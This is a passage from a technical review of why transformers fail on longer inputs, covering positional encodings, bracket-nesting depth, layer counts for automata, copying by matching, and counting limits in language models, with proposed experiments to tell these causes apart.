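Large drops at the end of the trained range also occur in networks that have no table of positions. Bae (2026), in *Anti-Periodic Positional Encoding*, trained 48 language models with 160 million or about 410 million parameters on 2,048-token stretches of text. Most used standard or modified rotary encodings, and six used no positional encoding. In the test, the models read a long text with a secret word in one of its sentences, then had to give that word. At 3,072 tokens, every rotary model scored exactly 0%, while the models without an encoding averaged 2.5%. From 4,096 tokens onwards, the models without an encoding also scored 0%.

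Accuracy alone is weak evidence of a cliff here. In the smaller models with standard rotary encoding, accuracy had already fallen from 63% at 512 tokens to 33% at 1,024 and 18% at 2,048, so a continued decline could also have brought it close to zero. The rank of the correct word among all possible next tokens is more informative. In the larger models, its median rank was between 2.5 and 6 at 2,048 tokens and worse than 8,400 at 3,072. Random guessing would give about 25,000. The rank worsened sharply between those two lengths, but Bae tested none in between, so the change could have happened within ten tokens or over several hundred.

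Unlike in the one-layer networks of Singh and colleagues, attention in these models did not stay fixed on an old position. Bae examined two of the smaller models, one with standard and one with modified rotary encoding. At 2,048 tokens, the layer that found the hidden sentence gave it 4.3% of its attention in the first model and 7.3% in the second. At 3,072 tokens, no layer in either model gave it more than 0.4%, about what a sentence of a dozen tokens would get if attention were spread evenly over the text.

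The dilution formula cannot explain such a fall. It predicts that making a text 50% longer reduces the target's weight by at most a third, but here the weight fell by a factor of more than ten, so the scores must have changed. Bae suggests that they changed because the models had never trained on the queries and keys that occur at such lengths, although the experiment does not isolate this cause.

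The same models could still predict ordinary text, though less well. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model chooses between, rose from 30 at 2,048 tokens to 51 at 4,096 in the smaller standard models. The failure was much more abrupt in a task that depends on one distant sentence than in ordinary prediction, where nearby words are often enough.

Singh and colleagues give a second example, in which the cause is clearer. They replaced softmax in their rotary networks with linear attention, which uses the raw scores as weights. When the target was two tokens back, accuracy was 0.96 at 16 tokens, 0.09 at 32 and 0.07 at 48. The same network with softmax scored 1.00 at all three lengths.

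Rotary encoding has no table, but the training strings contained only 16 distances, from 0 to 15. The network's average score at each distance is a sum of 32 waves, each with an adjustable height and starting point. With 64 adjustable numbers and only 16 values to fit, many curves match at the trained distances but differ at longer ones. Training with linear attention produced a curve that gave stray weight to the new distances, while training with softmax produced one that peaks at the target and stays lower elsewhere. A cliff in a network with a relative encoding can therefore come from untrained distances.

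### Which features of a cliff point to positions

The place where each run fails is more informative than the steepness of the drop. A learned table ends at the same position in every run. If ten runs with different seeds all fail at the first untrained position, the cause is probably something that ends with the trained range, such as the table or the set of trained distances. The end of the table does not explain runs that fail at different lengths, such as 17, 23 and 30 tokens. Agreement between runs is not conclusive, because networks without any positional encoding also tend to collapse soon after the trained range on languages that have no C-RASP program.

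A researcher can infer where the network was attending from its wrong answers. If attention stays fixed on one position, as in the one-layer networks with a learned encoding, the wrong answers should match the token at that position much more often than chance, even as the string grows. This can be checked from saved outputs alone. If attention has spread out, the wrong answers should lean towards symbols that are common in the string. A fixed position is good evidence of a position-bound lookup, but spread-out attention does not rule one out. In the two-layer network with a learned encoding, the relevant head's attention also spread out on long strings.

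Comparing two tasks on the same kind of network narrows down the cause further. A cliff on "return the previous token" but not on "return the third token" suggests a rule based on absolute positions, while the opposite result suggests a rule based on distance. If accuracy drops sharply on both tasks, the cause may be untrained vectors at the end of the string, which affect either task, or a more general problem such as attention spreading out.

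A fall to chance adds little to this evidence, because distances that did not occur in training can also cause one, and large language models can fail abruptly when they count repeated symbols. Most large language models use rotary encoding, which has no position vectors to leave untrained, so a position-bound lookup in the strict sense is an unlikely explanation for a cliff in these models. Untrained distances are a better first hypothesis.

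## Reading failures on deeply nested inputs

A transformer that handles shallow bracket strings may fail on deeply nested ones because its vectors can represent only so many nesting depths distinctly, or because its layers can combine only so many steps. These limits coincide in the cancelling network described earlier, where each level of nesting takes one layer, but they are generally separate. Two layers can be enough for brackets nested ten deep, and a task with no nesting can need more layers as its input grows.

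### How two layers can match nested brackets

The two-layer construction of Yao and colleagues predicts the next token in strings with several types of brackets nested at most D deep. At each position it must find the most recent unclosed bracket, because a closing bracket must match that bracket's type.

The first layer computes the same average as the averaging network described earlier, the depth d divided by the position i. This average is hard to use directly, since a depth of 2 comes out as 0.2 at position 10 and 0.02 at position 100. The feed-forward network therefore forms two numbers,

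d/i and (D + 2 − d)/i

and layer normalization rescales the pair to a fixed length. Dividing by i shrinks both numbers equally, so it drops out. What remains is a direction, at an angle θ given by

tan θ = d / (D + 2 − d)

For D = 10, depth 0 is at 0°, depth 5 at 36° and depth 10 at 79°, regardless of the token's position in the string.

The second layer uses these directions to find the open bracket. In a string of n tokens, position i gives an earlier position j the score

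score = 20D² × (cosine of the angle between their directions) + 2 × (1 if j holds an opening bracket, otherwise 0) + j/n

The first term is so large that only an opening bracket at the same depth can score highest, and the last term selects the latest of these. In "(()", the depths are 1, 2 and 1, so the third token attends to the first, which is the bracket still open.

For D = 10, the same arithmetic puts depths 11 and 12 at 85° and 90°, and attention still finds the right bracket. From depth 13, the number 12 − d is negative, and the feed-forward network's activation function sets it to zero. All deeper positions then point in the same direction as depth 12 and attend to the latest opening bracket at that depth. The model therefore predicts the type of a bracket further out, which is correct only by chance. The failure is abrupt and starts where the string first reaches depth 13, whatever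 the string's length.

A second version of the construction, which accepts or rejects whole strings, gives all depths above D the same vector and treats them as errors. This is correct for a language that forbids deeper strings, but it complicates scoring on strings deeper than those in training. If no training string is deeper than D, an opening bracket never follows a token at depth D, so a network that never predicts one there has learned the data correctly. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) explicitly counts opening brackets as legal only below the depth bound. On deeper strings, researchers should therefore score the type of each closing bracket, because the correct type is the same with or without a bound.

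The depth cap is avoidable in theory. Yao and colleagues show that replacing D with the string length gives every possible depth its own direction. The network then needs the length as an input, and neighbouring directions get closer as strings grow, so precision becomes the limit instead. Yao and colleagues doubt that training would find this solution.

### What trained bracket networks do

Trained networks partly resemble the construction. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020) had already found that second-layer attention picks out the correct earlier bracket. The pattern became less regular on more deeply nested inputs. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning distinct directions for an unlimited range of depths.

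In their main experiment, Yao and colleagues used eight bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. They trained on strings of up to 700 tokens and tested on strings of 701 to 1,400. They counted a closing bracket as correct if the network gave the right type more than 80% of the probability it assigned to closing brackets. They compared learned position encodings, sine-and-cosine encodings, and a single number proportional to the position. With two or more layers, all three gave nearly perfect accuracy on trained lengths, but only the single number did so on longer strings.

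They then trained two-layer networks with the single-number encoding on 16 languages, with 2 to 128 bracket types and maximum depths of 3 to 15. Accuracy was above 94% for every language on strings up to twice the trained length. No test string exceeded the maximum depth allowed in training, so these results show that the networks generalize to longer strings, but not whether they generalize to deeper ones.

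Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer networks on strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, then tested them on strings nested up to 20 deep. They measured accuracy only on closing brackets at least ten positions from their matching opening brackets. Accuracy was about 75% on the deeper strings, compared with nearly 100% on new bracket arrangements at depths seen in training.

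A sharp depth limit might not show up in that average, because a deep string also contains many shallow brackets. When Friedman and colleagues split the results by depth, the network still succeeded in some cases at depths 11 and 12. The hand-built network for D = 10 also works up to depth 12, but this may be a coincidence, since the trained network represented depth differently. Its vectors separated odd depths from even ones especially strongly, and when it made mistakes at shallower depths, it tended to attend to brackets two levels too high or too low.

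Besides confusing one depth with another, the network sometimes gave too much attention to other tokens even when the correct bracket scored highest. When Friedman and colleagues replaced the second layer's attention with a version that gives all the weight to the highest-scoring token, accuracy on deep strings rose slightly, mainly at the greatest depths and where that token was already the right one. To find out whether such networks use the depth their vectors encode, researchers have to alter the vectors, as *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) does.

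### Combining steps in pairs

The limit on composed steps applies to any task in which each symbol updates a state. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied such tasks as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. They proved that a transformer can process T symbols with about log₂ T layers, instead of the T layers it would need to apply one symbol at a time.

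Suppose a ball lies under one of three cups, and each symbol swaps either the left pair (L) or the right pair (R). A network can store a move as a table that lists where the ball ends up from each starting cup:

| Start | After L | After R | After L, then R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | middle | left | right |
| Middle | left | right | left |
| Right | right | middle | middle |

The last column is also a table of the same kind, so the network can combine two moves without knowing where the ball is. In the first layer, each position combines its own move with the previous one. In the second layer, it combines the result with the table from two positions back, giving a table that covers four moves. In the third, it uses the table from four positions back to cover eight. After L layers, each position has a table for the last 2^L moves, so seven layers cover 128.

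With only three layers, the table at the ninth move leaves out the first move, which can put the ball under the wrong cup. Whether this limit causes a sharp drop in accuracy as inputs get longer depends on the task. Suppose some symbols return the ball to the left cup. Everything before the latest of these resets is irrelevant, so the same three layers give the right answer at any length if one of the last eight symbols is a reset. If half of all symbols are resets, an average of one in 256 long strings has no reset in its last eight symbols.

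Bracket matching with limited depth is also a task of this kind, with the list of open brackets as the state. But eight bracket types and a depth of up to 10 give over a billion possible lists, and the pairwise method needs vectors with more entries than there are states. The construction of Yao and colleagues avoids this by storing only the depth and looking up the bracket type when needed. Liu and colleagues prove that many other automata also have solutions whose number of layers does not grow with input length. One exception is tracking the order of five objects as symbols rearrange them. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fixed number of layers can do this at every length with a reasonable width.

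Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs reached over 99% per-token accuracy on new strings of the same length if the network had enough layers. Two layers were enough for brackets nested up to four deep. Tracking all 120 orders of five objects took 13 layers, but so did tracking the 24 orders of four objects, for which a fixed number of layers is enough in theory, whatever the string length. The number of layers needed in training is therefore a poor guide to which construction a network has learned, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that their networks learned the constructions in their proofs.

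### Recurrent networks, scratchpads and recency bias

Liu and colleagues also trained networks on two tasks, parity and brackets of two types, using strings of 40 symbols, and tested them on lengths from 8 to 128. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, was perfect at every length on both tasks. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond 40 symbols.

No bracket string in training or testing was nested more than four deep, so the drop in accuracy on longer strings is not evidence of a failure on deep nesting. Much of the drop came from unfamiliar positions. Shifting all the positions in each training batch by a random number up to 400 raised accuracy on longer strings considerably for both brackets and parity, though not to 100%, and removing the position encoding had a similar effect. On parity, accuracy also fell because longer strings had counts of 1s that rarely or never occurred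 in training.

Liu and colleagues then tried a scratchpad, in which the network outputs the state after each symbol and can use it when processing the next. This makes the step-by-step method possible with few layers, because each prediction needs only the previous state and the current symbol. The scratchpad alone did not improve accuracy on longer strings. The network could still compute the answer from all the symbols at once, without using the recorded states. When they also added a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby tokens, the transformer had perfect accuracy at all tested lengths. Using a scratchpad is slower, because the network has to produce the states one after another instead of processing the whole string in parallel.

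### How many layers a given length needs

The pairwise construction of Liu and colleagues needs different weights for each input length, so it does not describe one network that works on longer and longer strings. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed this restriction by repeating a block of layers with the same weights. The number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the length. If the weights may differ from layer to layer, they need fewer layers for strings of length n:

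layers = 4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 symbols and 80 layers for about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.) These lengths are guaranteed to be possible for any finite automaton, and many automata need far fewer layers.

To see what training achieves, Merrill and Sabharwal used a hard case, tracking the 60 orders of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. They trained networks on sequences of up to 1,024 symbols and recorded the last position with at least 95% accuracy, taking the best run for each size. With 6 to 24 layers, the results fitted

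layers = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8

which gives a limit of about 23 symbols for 6 layers, 55 for 12 and 313 for 24. Every 4.8 extra layers doubled the length. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven symbols.

All these limits lie inside the trained range, so a network with too few layers can fail at lengths it was trained on, and adding layers moves the failure point. The failure point of a position-bound lookup depends instead on the longest training length.

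Some tasks need more layers for reasons unrelated to length. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) trained transformers without position encoding on a series of languages, each requiring one more layer of counting than the last. Networks with the predicted number of layers mostly reached 100% accuracy, even on strings up to twice the trained length. For these languages, a plot of accuracy against length alone will not show what determines the required number of layers.

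### Why a depth limit can look like a length limit

Random balanced strings nest more deeply as they get longer, which is why the cancelling network's accuracy declined smoothly with length despite its sharp depth limit. For strings of n bracket pairs drawn uniformly at random, the average nesting depth is about

√(πn) − 1.5

which is 11 for strings of 100 symbols and about 24 for strings of 400. Quadrupling the length roughly doubles the depth.

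Suppose a network with one bracket type accepts every balanced string up to depth 10 and rejects every deeper one. On random balanced strings, its accuracy is:

| Length | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 85% | 64% | 45% | 14% | 4% |

Scoring each closing bracket separately would make this decline even gentler, because most brackets in a deep string are shallower than its maximum.

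Only about 2% of random balanced strings of 40 symbols are deeper than 10, so a network trained on them gets few examples that deep, even if the deepest training string reaches 15. Yao and colleagues allowed for this by using longer training strings for deeper languages, with a limit of 84 tokens for a maximum depth of 3 and 1,620 tokens for a maximum depth of 15. Except at the smallest depth, the limit is about seven times the square of the maximum depth. Researchers should report how often each depth occurred in training, as well as the maximum.

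### A grid of length against depth

To separate the two properties, a researcher can test every combination of several lengths and depths, for example lengths of 20, 40, 80 and 160 and depths of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Some cells must stay empty, because a string of depth d has at least 2d symbols. Accuracy in the other cells should depend on the mechanism as follows:

| Mechanism | Long, shallow strings | Short, deep strings | What should move the limit |
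|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors that distinguish only some depths | right | wrong | deeper training strings |
| One level of brackets cancelled per layer | right | wrong | more layers |
| Steps combined in pairs | wrong if a bracket stays open too long | right | more layers |
| Position-bound lookup | wrong beyond the trained length | right | training on later positions |
| Precision-limited average | gradually worse | right | more precise arithmetic |

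With length on the grid's horizontal axis and depth on its vertical axis, a depth cap appears as a horizontal boundary and a position-bound lookup as a vertical one. If the model uses a precision-limited average, accuracy should fall gradually with length at every depth. A slanted boundary would suggest that both length and depth matter. This might happen if attention leaks to more tokens in longer strings and the vectors for greater depths lie closer together.

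Researchers also need to control the distance between matching brackets. A string of 100 symbols and depth 12 can consist of twelve nested pairs followed by 38 copies of "()", or of eleven nested pairs with 39 copies of "()" inside the innermost one. Matching brackets are at most 23 positions apart in the first string, while those in the eleven nested pairs of the second are at least 79 apart. A network that can combine steps over only 64 symbols could match all the brackets in the first string but not the eleven nested pairs in the second. Researchers should vary this distance within each cell and place the deep part at different positions. They should also score the nested pairs separately, since correct matches on the easy copies of "()" can hide errors on the nested pairs.

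### Experiments that vary length and depth separately

*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) gives the clearest example of failure that depends on nesting depth rather than length. It describes a small transformer trained on inputs of at most 12 tokens with no more than one level of brackets. Its accuracy was 100% on flat inputs of 1,000 tokens but 0% on "((id))", which has only five tokens because "id" counts as one. The network failed at every tested depth from two upwards, so length cannot be the cause.

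Adding deeper training examples raised the limit to depth seven on purely nested inputs, but the network then lost its ability to handle longer ones. The same trade-off occurred in a very different kind of network, whose cells exchange information only with their neighbours, so the paper attributes the trade-off to the training procedure rather than to transformers. Retraining to move one boundary of the grid can also move the other, so the whole grid needs to be measured again afterwards.

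*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) found a similar contrast in a small transformer. The model handled inputs lengthened by repeating a bracketed symbol at the same depth, but became unreliable on inputs lengthened by adding levels of nesting. The same was true of arithmetic expressions, even though the shallow ones had more terms to evaluate.

Deep nesting does not always cause failure, however. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* shows that, for every fixed maximum depth, the language of balanced brackets of one type has a C-RASP program. Transformers tend to generalize to longer strings when such a program exists. Like the experiments of Yao and colleagues, this result concerns languages with a fixed depth limit, so it gives reason to expect success on longer strings that are no deeper than those in training, but not on deeper ones.

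How much a depth limit reveals also depends on the number of bracket types. With one type, a network can handle any depth by comparing the counts of opening and closing brackets, so one that fails just above its trained depth has missed a simple general solution. With two or more types, the network must also find each bracket's partner. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that transformers with a left-to-right mask but no position encoding cannot do this for strings of unlimited depth. Such a network must fail at some depth, so only the depth at which it starts failing is evidence about what it learned.

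## Reading failures on repeated symbols and unfamiliar counts

Repeated symbols and unfamiliar counts, like deep nesting, become more common as random strings get longer, so failures on them can look like a length limit. Such failures can occur when a network copies by matching tokens, when it looks up counts in a table, or when its vectors for repeated tokens become too similar to tell apart.

### Copying by matching

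A transformer can use an induction head to copy a string without tracking positions. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which records in each token's vector which token came before it.

Suppose the input is "a c d b >" and the network has written "a c" so far. Only one earlier token, d, has a record of c, so the head outputs d. Now suppose the input is "a c a b >" and the network has written "a c a". The next symbol should be b, but the c and the b in the input and the c in the output all have a record of a, so c has two matches and b has only one.

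A head that matched the last two tokens would solve this case, because "c a" was followed only by b. But longer strings contain longer repeats. Suppose a network matches the last ten tokens in random strings of two symbols. The expected number of pairs of positions where the same ten tokens are followed by different symbols is 0.02 at length 20, 0.4 at length 50 and 2 at length 100. Accuracy would decline smoothly with length, although the method fails only at these repeats.

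Zhou and colleagues showed the effect of repeats in 2023. Their networks, trained on strings of up to 40 different tokens, copied strings of 50 tokens perfectly. On strings made from only two tokens, the networks failed at longer lengths. Training covered every position in both tasks, so untrained position vectors cannot explain the difference.

The failure is consistent with the proof that no C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings, but it does not rule out a transformer that can do so at practical lengths. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer with rotary encoding can copy two-symbol strings exactly, even at lengths well above the limit on the size of its weights. Such networks may fail because training does not find this solution.

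### What pretraining changed

Large language models might have overcome this problem by training on so much text. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models on random strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits. The models copied almost perfectly, with or without repeated symbols. They were worse at copying backwards, and worse at naming the token to the left of a given token than the one to its right. C-RASP predicts no difference between the two directions. The researchers suggest that pretraining strengthens induction heads more than anti-induction heads, which output the token before the match instead of the one after it.

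Fifty symbols is a short input for these models, and they did make errors on random filler text of about 500 tokens. Veitsman and colleagues classed a token as ambiguous if different tokens could follow it in the text. Almost all the errors began at ambiguous tokens, as matching predicts. The strength of this evidence depends on how common such tokens were. If nine tokens in ten were ambiguous, errors at random places would mostly begin there too. The same models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, perhaps because they could use the meaning to select the right continuation.

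They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters and learned absolute positions, on ten copying and retrieval tasks. They trained it on lengths of up to 100, with random starting positions, and tested it on lengths of 101 to 200. It copied strings of unique tokens perfectly in both directions, but its accuracy dropped on strings with repeats. It could still name the neighbour of a repeated token's first occurrence, but not reliably the neighbour of its last. C-RASP correctly predicted the outcome on all ten tasks. Fine-tuning had therefore removed the difference between directions but not the difficulty with repeats. These results come from a single model and include only runs whose training error reached zero.

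Switching off attention heads showed that the fine-tuned models did copy unique tokens by matching. Without induction heads, accuracy at forward copying fell to zero and backward copying was unaffected. Without anti-induction heads, the reverse happened. The researchers did not run this test on strings with repeated tokens, so the models may copy those in another way.

### A table of counts

A network can compute parity by counting the 1s and looking up whether the count is odd or even. In the network Liu and colleagues describe, attention averages over the string, and the feed-forward network stores the answer for each count in four units, which together output 1 near that count and 0 everywhere else. Strings of 40 symbols have 41 possible counts, so the network needs 164 units. If a count has no stored answer, all the outputs are 0 and the network has no basis for an answer.

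A trained network of this kind would have reliable entries only for counts that were common in training. To test for this, Liu and colleagues trained networks on strings of 40 symbols in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, then tested them on strings of the same length in which the probability of a 1 ranged from 5% to 95%. The transformers' accuracy, averaged over 25 runs, fell sharply as the probability moved away from 50% (the paper gives the accuracies only as plots). An LSTM's accuracy stayed perfect throughout. Neither length nor position had changed, so the transformers' failure must come from the content of the strings.

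About 96% of the training strings contained between 14 and 26 1s. When 95% of the symbols are 1s, a typical string contains 38. The chance of a training string containing that many was less than one in a billion, and the networks were trained on at most about five million strings.

When Liu and colleagues sorted the test strings by their number of 1s, accuracy was lower for low counts than for high ones. If the networks had used a table that depended on the count alone, the opposite would be expected, because they had to output the parity after every symbol and so practiced low counts near the beginning of every training string. The researchers suggest that the networks had learned counts together with positions. A count of 2 is common near the fourth symbol but almost never occurs near the fortieth. The effect of shifting positions at random during training supports this, since it significantly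 improved accuracy on low counts.

This does not explain why high counts were easier, since they were rare at every position. The scoring may be partly responsible. If Liu and colleagues used per-token accuracy here, as in their main experiments, about two thirds of the scored outputs in a string with 38 ones had familiar counts of 26 or less.

On random strings, a network that uses a table of counts loses accuracy gradually as length increases. Suppose the table has correct entries for counts from 0 to 30 and the network guesses above that. Its accuracy is 97% at 50 symbols, 78% at 60, 57% at 70 and 51% at 80. The same results show a sudden drop at 31 when plotted against the number of 1s.

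A collapse just beyond the trained range therefore needs a different explanation. The parity networks of Zhou and colleagues did no better than chance on strings only five tokens longer than those in training. If the test strings were random, most still had familiar counts, so a table based on count alone would have given the right answer for those. The networks did much better when they could write out the running parity at each 1, which removes the need for a count. With this method, most runs handled strings of 50 symbols perfectly when the longest training strings had at least about 35.

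Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network shows that parity does not require a table. As strings grow, this network's confidence should fall for familiar and unfamiliar counts alike, while a network with a table should fail mainly on particular counts.

### When repeated tokens merge

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) argues that long runs of the same token make different inputs almost indistinguishable. It compares a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. As the sequence grows, the final vectors for the two inputs get arbitrarily close, and limited numerical precision eventually makes them equal. The network must then give both inputs the same answer, even though their counts differ by one.

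A simplified case shows how quickly this can happen. As in the model of Shaffy and colleagues for counting spaces, a run of n ones receives a share n/(n + g) of the attention, if the question before the run gets as much attention as g ones. Adding a 1 raises this share by

g / ((n + g)(n + g + 1))

With g = 20, the difference is 0.004 at 50 ones and 0.00007 at 500. A difference of 0.004 is about one step in bfloat16, so at 50 ones the format can barely represent the effect of adding another 1. For long runs, the difference shrinks in proportion to the inverse square of the length. The choice of 20 is arbitrary, and with a larger value the merging would happen at a greater length.

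The proof assumes that position information fades to zero with distance, which is not obviously true of rotary encoding. Barbero and colleagues nevertheless measured a similar effect in Gemma 7B, a language model from 2024. When they added one more 1 to a string of about 50 ones, the final vectors changed by an amount close to the limit of machine precision. The vectors remained distinct at longer lengths when the digits varied. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit also kept them distinct.

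They found matching failures in Gemini 1.5. When the model was asked for the last symbol of a sequence of 1s followed by a single 0, it began to answer 1 at around 300 symbols. A hint that the answer was not necessarily 1 helped considerably, so the model could still find the 0 if something directed its attention there. In counting tasks, it often answered 100 for sequences of about 100 items or more. Merging explains why a model might confuse 150 with 151, but not why it would answer 100.

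Later studies found that some counting failures have other causes. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, examined five Llama and Qwen models that miscounted repeated words. A linear readout of the models' internal vectors gave the correct count almost perfectly at every layer after the embedding, so the vectors had not merged. Instead, a late layer overwrote the count.

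In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) obtained a less clear result with longer runs in six models. Once a model had begun to miscount, no layer they examined contained the exact count. In five of the six, the readout from an early layer still rose with the true count, but only 0.3 to 0.5 times as fast as before. Partial merging could cause this, but the models were worse at counting a symbol among other symbols than in an unbroken run. If merging were the main problem, mixing in other symbols should have helped, unless having to pick out the right symbol outweighed the benefit.

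### Repetition with length held fixed

Longer runs contain both more tokens and more repetition. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition, Not Length*, separated the two in text-to-speech models. They repeated one word up to 32 times in sentences such as "The dog was very big", and paired each sentence with another of the same number of words in which no word appeared twice in a row. They counted the spoken words by transcribing the audio with speech recognition software.

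With six or more repetitions, the six models spoke the right number of words in 18.2% of the repeated sentences and 94.3% of the paired ones, so length cannot explain the failure. A seventh model, which the researchers set aside until they had finalized their analysis, showed a gap of 64.4 percentage points. They had predicted 65.3, but with a wide 95% interval of 6 to 93.

The researchers then changed how many words passed before the pattern repeated, while keeping the total fixed. Four models gave these results:

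| Words in the repeating pattern | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 10.4% | 47.9% | 73.6% | 93.1% |

This looks like the problem with copying by matching, since identical words don't mark the model's place in the sentence as different words would. But matching one word at a time cannot be the whole explanation, because the models were right 92.9% of the time on sentences with 24 such words and a pattern of eight, where every word still occurs three times.

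Borodin and colleagues also tested an explanation related to merging, in which repetition pulls the model's internal state towards a fixed point, so the states after different numbers of repetitions become the same. They measured how much small differences in the state grew or shrank from one repetition to the next. A factor below 1 would mean that the states were converging. The factors in five models ranged from 21 to 348, so they rejected the explanation.

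This result does not refute Barbero and colleagues, because they compare two separate inputs rather than successive states during one output. In a measurement closer to their claim, the number of distinguishable states grew with added repetitions about half as fast as in the paired sentences, but in most of the models it kept growing. Putting commas or the word "and" between the repetitions did not help the speech models, whereas commas had kept Gemma's vectors apart.

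### Abrupt counting limits in large language models

Dai and Fan measured how far 205 language models could count a repeated symbol. They showed each model a sequence such as "a, a, a" and asked how many items it contained. The sequences started at one item and grew by one each time. Models could not use tools, and only the exact number counted as correct. They then found the length that best separated mostly right answers from mostly wrong ones.

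Every model with a measurable limit lost count, at a median of 50 items. The highest limit was 627, for Claude Opus 4, while the newer Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% as the number of items increased by about a tenth of the limit. These limits are far below the models' maximum input lengths. Between models released in 2023 and those released in 2026, the median limit rose by a factor of 1.6, while the maximum input length rose about 80-fold.

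Changing the symbols changes the length at which accuracy drops, even though the curve resembles that of a lookup tied to position. Claude Sonnet 5 counted up to 89 items when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs did. In one model, section signs cut the counting range by three quarters while adding only a tenth of a token per item. A limit tied to position would have stayed at about the same number of tokens.

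The limit still depends mostly on the model. In a comparison of 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and separator, the model accounted for 77% of the variation in the limit (on a logarithmic scale) and the symbols for 6%. The rest came from interactions between the two and from noise. In a group of six models with more similar limits, the shares were 39% and 30%. Comparisons between models with similar limits should therefore use several symbols.

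Letting the models reason before answering did not raise the median limit across 77 pairs of settings. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes help little here because the items are identical, so a model cannot tell which item a note refers to. Copying a long run has the same difficulty, because it is hard to tell where to stop even though the next symbol is obvious. The two models they tested copied runs correctly only up to a few hundred items.

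The wrong answers are evidence that neighbouring counts did not merge, at least in Gemini 3.7 Flash. Past its limit, the model was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 wrong answers. When asked for only the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 tests at lengths of up to 479. If neighbouring counts had merged, it should have started getting the last digit wrong first. But the model reasons at length before it answers, so it may have dropped the hundred in its written working.

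### Different kinds of counting error

Models can also make different mistakes on the same short lists. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items, asking for the number of items in each. The table shows accuracy on lists of common words, and the share of wrong answers that were too low. The gap is accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items minus accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, over all types of list.

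| Model | Accuracy | Even–odd gap (points) | Errors too low | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | +40 | 46% | odd counts become even |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 45% | +39 | 92% | odd counts become even |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | +36 | 75% | odd counts become even |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | +24 | 94% | odd counts become even |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | +10 | 11% | odd counts become even, weakly |
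| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | +5 | 95% | a few mid-sized answers |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | −24 | 99% | counts too low |

These patterns overlap, since answering 10 for a list of 11 items is both an odd-to-even error and an undercount. They can also differ within a model family. Gemma 2 9B did not show the larger Gemma model's odd-to-even pattern and instead gave the same mid-sized answer for many of the longer lists.

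An accuracy curve with wide bins would miss the odd-to-even pattern. Qwen 2.5 32B was right on all 10-item lists but only 5% of 11-item lists. A researcher who tested only those two lengths would see a sharp drop in accuracy and miss the recovery at 12.

The number of tokens does not explain these errors. Lists of random letters and digits used about four times as many tokens per item as lists of common words, but all seven models were 7 to 24 percentage points more accurate on them. The random items were also more distinctive, which may have helped. When a model's answer was wrong, Ait Hou and colleagues could still recover the true count from its internal vectors with 85% to 96% accuracy. As in Venkatesh's models, the difficulty was in turning the count into an answer.

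### Choosing what to plot instead of length

To find out whether a network fails on content, a researcher can hold length fixed and plot accuracy against the property in question. Each of the three mechanisms predicts a different result:

| Mechanism | What to vary at one length | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Copying by matching | how many stretches repeat with different continuations | the output continues from the wrong occurrence |
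| Table of counts | how many 1s the string contains | counts that were rare in training |
| Merging of repeated tokens | the longest run of one symbol | confusion between neighbouring counts |

A test of copying could use strings of 60 symbols drawn from alphabets of 60, 20, 8 or 2 symbols. A network that copies by matching should do worse as the alphabet shrinks, and its first error in each string should come where the stretch it is matching appears earlier with two different continuations. A test of merging can compare one run of 60 ones followed by 40 zeros with six runs of ten ones separated by zeros. Both strings can have the same length and the same number of ones, so that only the runs differ.

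Testing for a table of counts requires a second plot that holds the count fixed and varies the length. If the table depends only on the count, the network should be as accurate on 20 ones among 200 symbols as on 20 ones among 40. If the network learned counts together with positions, its accuracy should fall as the string grows, even though the count is familiar.

In retrieval tasks, the gap between two occurrences of the same token may be the useful measure. Suppose a network finds the last occurrence by giving each token 2% less attention for every step back. An occurrence 100 positions later than the other then gets about seven times as much attention, but one only five positions later gets just 10% more. Such a network would fail mainly when the two occurrences are close together, whatever the length of the string. Distance back to the token did not by itself cause GPT-2's failure in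 the tests by Veitsman and colleagues. Every occurrence was in the first half of the string, yet accuracy stayed perfect for the first occurrence and dropped for the last.

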